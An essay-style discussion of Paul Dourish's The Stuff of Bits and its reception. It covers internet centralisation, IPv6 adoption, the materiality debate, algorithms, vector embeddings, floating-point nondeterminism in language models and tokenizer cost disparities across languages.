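The internet runs on wires, each of which has an owner. Since private carriers replaced the US government's research backbone in 1995, most owners have needed to make money by charging for traffic or renting out capacity. Dourish calls the result feudal, because it depends on lasting commitments between unequal parties more than on quick purchases in an open market. National borders also persist online, for example in rules about which films people may watch in each country.

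Dourish illustrates this with a dispute from the early 2010s. Netflix paid a carrier, Cogent, to deliver its films to internet providers such as Comcast. Cogent began sending Comcast more traffic than their agreement allowed, and the two companies argued over who should deal with the shortage of capacity. In 2014 Netflix paid Comcast for direct access to its network and placed its servers there. Such arrangements are slow to undo because they involve buildings and equipment. Networks that want to connect in Los Angeles have to put machines where other networks already have them, such as the office tower One Wilshire, which sold for $437.5 million in 2013.

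The word "feudal" suits a household with only one broadband supplier, but it suits Netflix less well because Netflix solved its problem by making a different deal.

Dourish also distinguishes three things people may mean when they call the internet decentralised. They may mean the idea of an internetwork, in which separate networks connect in any convenient arrangement and packets get through as long as some path exists. They may mean the protocols, which let each router choose a packet's next step but require unique addresses and autonomous systems. Or they may mean the network people actually built, with its cables, companies and contracts. The idea of an internetwork allows a very loose structure, but that doesn't mean the network people built has one.

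The distinction is useful even for the internet's ancestor, the ARPANET, which many people remember as free of central control. *The myth of the decentralised internet* (Mathew, 2016) describes how the ARPANET's gateways chose routes independently while a single firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, monitored and managed them all under a government contract. Mathew concludes that the internet was never decentralised and prefers the word "distributed", meaning it has several centres of power.

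### Protocols, markets or law?

Places and services that share a protocol often differ in how concentrated they are, which suggests that protocols don't cause most of the concentration. Email's standards let anybody run a mail server, and in the early days many organisations did. Nottingham (2023), in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, explains that fighting spam has made running a server much harder, so people hand the job to large companies. A large provider can also treat mail from a small server as unwanted, and the server's owner can do little about it. Nottingham argues that decentralised standards may be necessary to keep control from concentrating but are not sufficient, because the causes often lie outside the technology.

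The law can also concentrate control over networks that use the same protocols. BGP neither requires this nor prevents it. In another chapter of Parks and Starosielski's collection, Sarah Harris reports that Türk Telekom still controlled 95% of Turkey's internet backbone after its privatisation in 2005. A 2007 law gave the courts power to ban websites, and from 2011 the providers that rented access from Türk Telekom had to block whatever was on a secret list.

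The market has shaped even the distribution of addresses, which is the best case for blaming the protocol. At the end of 2025 Amazon's networks announced about 158 million IPv4 addresses, and its main network accounted for 5% of all announced addresses. Amazon was founded in 1994, too late to receive one of the huge early blocks, and bought much of its space from organisations that had received them. The 32-bit format made addresses scarce, and Amazon could afford to buy them.

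*The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (2021) attributes centralisation to both design and demand. Some features of the internet created points of control, and people's wish for protection and convenience let a few organisations take them over. This is easier to defend than a purely technical explanation. Dourish's routing chapter is harder to classify as technical or economic, because it counts "the economics of access" among the material consequences of the internet's form. If prices are also material, then a material explanation can't be an alternative to a market one.

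IPv6, the subject of Dourish's *The once and future internet* (2018), comes closer to a test, because it removes the shortage of addresses and changes little else. It uses 128-bit addresses, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. The standard appeared in 1996, but more than twenty years later Dourish still described it as not widely deployed. He uses the case to study how a technical solution can become an infrastructural problem as people's use of a network changes.

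The packet format caused part of the delay. An IPv4 packet has no room for a 128-bit address, so a machine that uses only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6. A network that switched early still had to support the old protocol. Home routers also began sharing one IPv4 address among many devices by rewriting the addresses on packets, which eased the shortage. This sharing also stopped outsiders from connecting directly to a computer at home, which is one more reason to rent space on a company's server.

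The rest of the delay looks economic. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) points out that IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, so its main benefit was avoiding a future shortage, and markets tend to discount future risks. Established providers had already paid for IPv4 networks and wanted a return on them, while newcomers could save money by starting with IPv6.

Dourish's description is now out of date. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that the share of Google's users who reach it over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 42%, after weighting each country by its number of internet users. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush objected that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube, and put the share at a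 large exchange in Seattle at about 10%. The Seattle figure is a share of traffic, not users, so it and Google's figure can both be right.

Adoption of the same protocol also varies widely between countries, from 73% in France to 10% in Spain. India, at 72%, is the most interesting case for studying concentration. Much of its adoption came from one very large mobile company, Reliance Jio, which built its network around IPv6. Addresses are no longer scarce for most Indian users, but Jio's customers still depend on the company to carry their packets.

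## How has the book been received, and what does it add to the understanding of AI?

Marlene Manoff reviewed the book for the journal *Technology and Culture* in September 2020. She found Dourish's account of the internet as a network of institutions convincing, and thought he had shown that both material and institutional causes make a network more or less centralised. She also credited him with writing about the design of software, since most scholars who study the material side of digital life write about hardware and large infrastructure. He accepts that software is easier to reshape than metal or plastic, but argues that developers still run into material limits.

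Manoff objects that the book stops too soon. Dourish writes that spreadsheet formats commit people to a way of seeing and working with data. Manoff expected him to go on to discuss how relying on spreadsheets affects institutions and the way they think, and what kinds of evidence and solutions spreadsheets encourage. Instead she found more about how the technology works and how it developed. The book describes itself as an attempt to bridge cultural practice and technological operation, but she thinks it gives the cultural side too little space.

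This seems fair to the spreadsheet and database chapters. Dourish gives databases about 34 pages, the most of the first four case chapters, so he had room to follow an actual office. It is less fair to the routing chapter, where the social point depends on the technical detail. A reader who doesn't know how routers store routes can't see why a university can change carriers and keep its addresses while a household can't. The publisher also promises only "an entry point" to questions of power, policy and polity, which is less than a bridge. The book provides that entry point but leaves most of the work on those questions to other people.

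Dourish has since taken up questions close to those that Manoff expected the spreadsheet chapter to reach. On his home page, he says he studies how people in city government come to see a problem as one that data tools might solve, and what they do when their needs don't quite fit the available platform. He also lists a 2024 paper with S. Lee on the institutional dynamics around data in local government.

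Dourish received the SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award for his career as a whole. UC Irvine's *Paul Dourish Receives SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award* (2025) quotes praise for his ideas about privacy, infrastructure and place-making, but this is little evidence of how his colleagues rate *The Stuff of Bits*.

### Is "materiality" a useful word?

Other scholars have doubts about the whole turn to materiality. The media scholar Jonathan Sterne's *“What Do We Want?” “Materiality!” “When Do We Want It?” “Now!”* appeared four years before Dourish's book and does not discuss him. Sterne recalls that many students of technology used to be constructivists, who emphasise how people and institutions shape technologies and their meaning. In the 1980s and 1990s this was a way to resist promoters who presented each new digital product as an unstoppable force. The constructivists argued this so thoroughly that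 Sterne can't think of a later text, including his own, with a new argument against technological utopianism. He suspects that scholars now want materiality because they want firm foundations, and he thinks the real disagreement is about what causes what.

Sterne is willing to study the wear on a record, the bandwidth of a channel or the routines that process a signal, provided that "materiality" also covers the relations around them. His complaint about repetition applies to Dourish's argument against the old slogans about cyberspace, which already had plenty of critics by 2017, but not to the case studies, since nobody in the 1990s could have written about NoSQL.

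Sterne also reminds readers that constructivism was useful, for example in helping feminists argue that a category such as "woman" has no fixed content. Someone who attributes a person's absence from a database to the properties of tables may forget that somebody chose the rows, as with the household table.

Hesmondhalgh (2022) argues in *The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research* that "infrastructure" has lost much of its usefulness as a term because researchers now use it for cables, algorithms, websites and social arrangements alike. He also says that some researchers claim to "materialize" an organisation's norms when they seem to mean only that they make the norms visible, and that many do not explain how an infrastructure works or what effects it has.

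In a footnote, Hesmondhalgh lists Dourish's 2015 essay on routing among the exceptions to this last criticism, and calls it unusual in explaining how the material and the immaterial are related. He doesn't exempt the later book, though its routing chapter deals with the same subject. Even the essay, however, treats prices as material, which is the sort of stretching of the term that Hesmondhalgh dislikes. He would like research on infrastructure to draw more on studies of ownership, investment and regulation. Such studies would help with a case like Netflix's deal with Comcast, where the packet format explains very little.

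### What surrounds an algorithm

Manoff asks how much technical expertise people need before they can comment on digital technology. Dourish had given a partial answer in *Algorithms and their Others*, his paper on Wirth's formula "algorithms + data structures = programs". He argues that social scientists who hope to influence computing should know what computer scientists mean by "algorithm", because critics who invent their own definition are unlikely to persuade computer scientists.

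To a computer scientist, an algorithm is an abstract description of a procedure, such as a way to sort a list. Wirth published his formula in 1975, when algorithms were the most prestigious part of the field, to insist that data structures mattered as much. Dourish adds several other things that we must study alongside the algorithm.

Studying only an algorithm can miss flaws in the code around it. Heartbleed, a security flaw that came to light in 2014, affected software that encrypts web traffic. The encryption algorithm was sound, but the code that answered a routine "are you still there?" message didn't check how much data it should send back, so it could also send whatever was next to that data in the server's memory, including passwords. Much of a typical program reads files, checks for errors and keeps logs, and computer scientists wouldn't call that code an algorithm.

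Another is how the parts of a system fit together. The internet relies on an algorithm that slows a sender down when the network gets congested. The algorithm governs the computers at both ends of a connection, and these may run code that different companies wrote and keep private, so an auditor would not find the algorithm in any one place.

What a program can do also depends on the machine that runs it. Dourish returns to the nuclear weapons scientists, who can keep the same simulation algorithm for years. When they get a faster computer, simulations that were impractical become practical and give them ideas for new designs. Similarly, an attacker who tries every possible password can succeed today with the same method that would have failed on the slower computers of decades ago.

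Finally, an algorithm's results depend on its data. In 2011, supporters of the Occupy Wall Street protests were surprised that the movement never appeared among Twitter's "trending topics", and some suspected censorship. Twitter's engineers denied it but couldn't say why the topic hadn't trended. They knew which factors the algorithm weighed, but the result also depended on what millions of people were posting at the time, and nobody could recreate those conditions. The list of trending topics also influenced what people posted next, so the algorithm helped produce its own data.

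Machine learning makes it harder to explain how a program works without discussing its data. A handwriting recogniser learns what an "A" looks like by finding arrangements of strokes that are common in thousands of examples labelled "A", not from a programmer's description. Dourish draws on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who gives three reasons why outsiders can't understand such systems: companies keep them secret, few people have the training to read them, and the patterns they use are statistical and don't correspond to human concepts. A regulator can demand access and hire experts, but the patterns still won't correspond to human concepts.

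When software sorts data into groups, people often name the groups afterwards. A shop's software may group customers who buy similar things, and an analyst then decides that one group consists of pregnant women, though the software found only that certain purchases go together. Dourish warns that analysts tend to find the kinds of people they already expected.

He also wrote that an audit cannot reveal what a machine-learning algorithm has learned. That now looks too strong, because researchers can now identify some of the patterns inside large models. His more lasting suggestion is to study how people organise data as closely as how they collect it. Debates about privacy mostly concern collection, but the same facts can be harmless or dangerous depending on how easily someone can search them.

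Dourish has said little in public about the AI systems that came later. In September 2023, he contributed a short statement on teaching to a University of California website (Dourish, 2023). He tells students that they can't rely on AI-generated text to be correct, and that it may help people who are unsure of their grammar but not much more. He says students already learn to assess the sources of what they find online, but with AI they can no longer see them. According to UC Irvine's *Ask the Experts*, he had recently set an exercise that began with students using ChatGPT to generate an essay.

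The remark about grammar fits the chatbots of 2023 better than today's. The point about sources is less dated, because although many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, readers can't tell from a link which parts of an answer came from the model's training.

Dourish also co-wrote a 2023 paper on explaining the decisions of machine-learning systems. UC Irvine's *Paul Dourish Elected Royal Society of Edinburgh Fellow* (2026) lists algorithmic culture and the materiality of information among his recent subjects, and quotes him saying his career is grounded in his time in computer science and AI at Edinburgh. None of this is a position on AI safety, and his publication list has no title on the subject.

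### From tables to vectors

In *Week 7*, a reading list for a university course, Posner assigns Dourish's article on NoSQL and includes an IBM explainer on vector embeddings as a useful reference. Posner doesn't explain the connection there, but Dourish's four properties of databases are fairly easy to apply to embeddings.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and a model produces it so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose a council embeds the letters it receives. A letter about mould on a bedroom wall becomes (0.6, 0.8), and one about parking becomes (0.96, −0.28). An officer searches for "damp flats", which becomes (0.8, 0.6). Each of these lists has length 1, so the software can measure similarity by multiplying the matching numbers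 and adding the results:

- Mould: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Parking: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × (−0.28) = 0.60

The search ranks the letter about mould first, although the letter contains neither "damp" nor "flats". In a relational database, somebody would have had to record that both were housing problems.

That is a gain in associativity, Dourish's term for how pieces of data are connected, but it makes other questions harder to answer. Every letter gets a score, so the search always returns something unless somebody sets a cut-off, whereas a query on a table can return no rows. An officer who wants every letter from 4 Mill Lane may also get letters from 14 Mill Lane, because the model represents the two addresses similarly.

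Granularity changes as well. Each letter is now a single point, so nobody can correct the street name inside the embedding. The council has to correct the letter and embed it again, and if it keeps copies of the index on several machines, it has to update every copy. Convergence becomes a bigger problem when the council buys a better embedding model, because numbers from the two models aren't comparable. If it has a million letters on file, it has to embed them all again before it can search them together.

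In the conference abstract *Near(by)ness*, Ciston asks how words became vectors and how language models represent and reproduce difference, and calls for "material reconsiderations" of these models. The council example gives that phrase a practical meaning, because two residents may write about problems they consider quite different and the embedding may put their messages in almost the same place.

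This is a different kind of materialism from Kate Crawford's in *Atlas of AI* (2021). Furste describes that book as mapping the places and physical systems that AI depends on, and the politics around them. Crawford later made *Calculating Empires* with Vladan Joler, a 24-metre map of technology and power since 1500. When they showed it in Milan, they also displayed silicon wafers, an Nvidia graphics chip and 28 samples of minerals used to make computers.

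A visitor could learn where a chip comes from by looking at those display cases, but not why a search for damp flats finds a letter about mould. Crawford's approach is much better for asking who bears the burdens of AI, and Dourish's for asking what a particular system makes easy or difficult. Furste's own reservation about the exhibition is that diagrams and display cases are static, while computing is a process.

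The two approaches overlap where the form of a representation affects how much computing a task needs. Blackwell, a Cambridge researcher who studies programming notations, describes large language models as "extravagantly material" because so much computation threatens environmental harm. Blackwell also argues that a notation is both a way to instruct a machine and a medium in which skilled people think and talk. A shorter notation for the same text could reduce the computation without changing the chip.

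### The same prompt, a different answer

Dourish's distinction between an algorithm and a running system helps explain why a language model can give two different answers to the same prompt, even when it is set to choose the highest-scoring next word every time. Dourish does not discuss this case, so the connection is an inference.

Part of the reason is the way computers store numbers. Many language models use bfloat16, a format that fits a number into 16 bits and keeps eight binary digits of precision. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers. The order of a sum can therefore change the result:

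| Order | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (256 + 1) + 1 | 257 rounds to 256, and so does the next 257 | 256 |
| 256 + (1 + 1) | 1 + 1 = 2, then 256 + 2 = 258 | 258 |

In exact arithmetic, both sums equal 258. Chips often keep running totals in a more precise format, which usually makes the errors far smaller than this but doesn't eliminate them.

Adding the numbers in a fixed order would still give the same rounding error every time. But a server usually processes requests from several users together, because a graphics chip works most efficiently on large batches. When the batch size changes, the software may split long sums differently across the chip. The rounding then depends partly on how many other people are using the service.

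Adding the numbers in a different order usually doesn't change the text. But suppose two candidate words score 20.01 and 20.00, and a different order lowers the first score by 0.02. The model then chooses the second word. Each later choice depends on the text so far, so after a few sentences the two answers may have little in common.

The model, its training and the prompt are the same in both runs, so someone who studied only the algorithm would expect identical answers. The difference matters to anyone testing a model, because a failure may not recur when they repeat the prompt. Engineers can make the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, but this can make it slower. As with the alphabetical list on tape, the effect depends on both the form and the machine.

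Tokenizers are more like the household table. A language model receives text as tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. A common way to build a tokenizer is to start with single bytes, find the pair that most often occurs together in a large sample of text, merge it into one token, and repeat this thousands of times. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces.

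In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, "hello" takes five bytes. The Hindi greeting *namaste*, written in its own script, takes 18, three for each of its six characters. If the sample used to build the tokenizer is mostly English, "hello" becomes one token, but *namaste* may remain several. If a paragraph takes 100 tokens in English and 250 in Hindi, a company that charges by the token will charge the Hindi speaker two and a half times as much for the same content. A model that can process 100,000 tokens at once can fit 1,000 such paragraphs in English but only 400 in Hindi.

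Faster chips can make each token cheaper, but they don't reduce the number of tokens. Developers can reduce it by using a larger set of tokens and a sample that contains more Hindi, but they then have to retrain at least part of any model that has already learned the old tokens.
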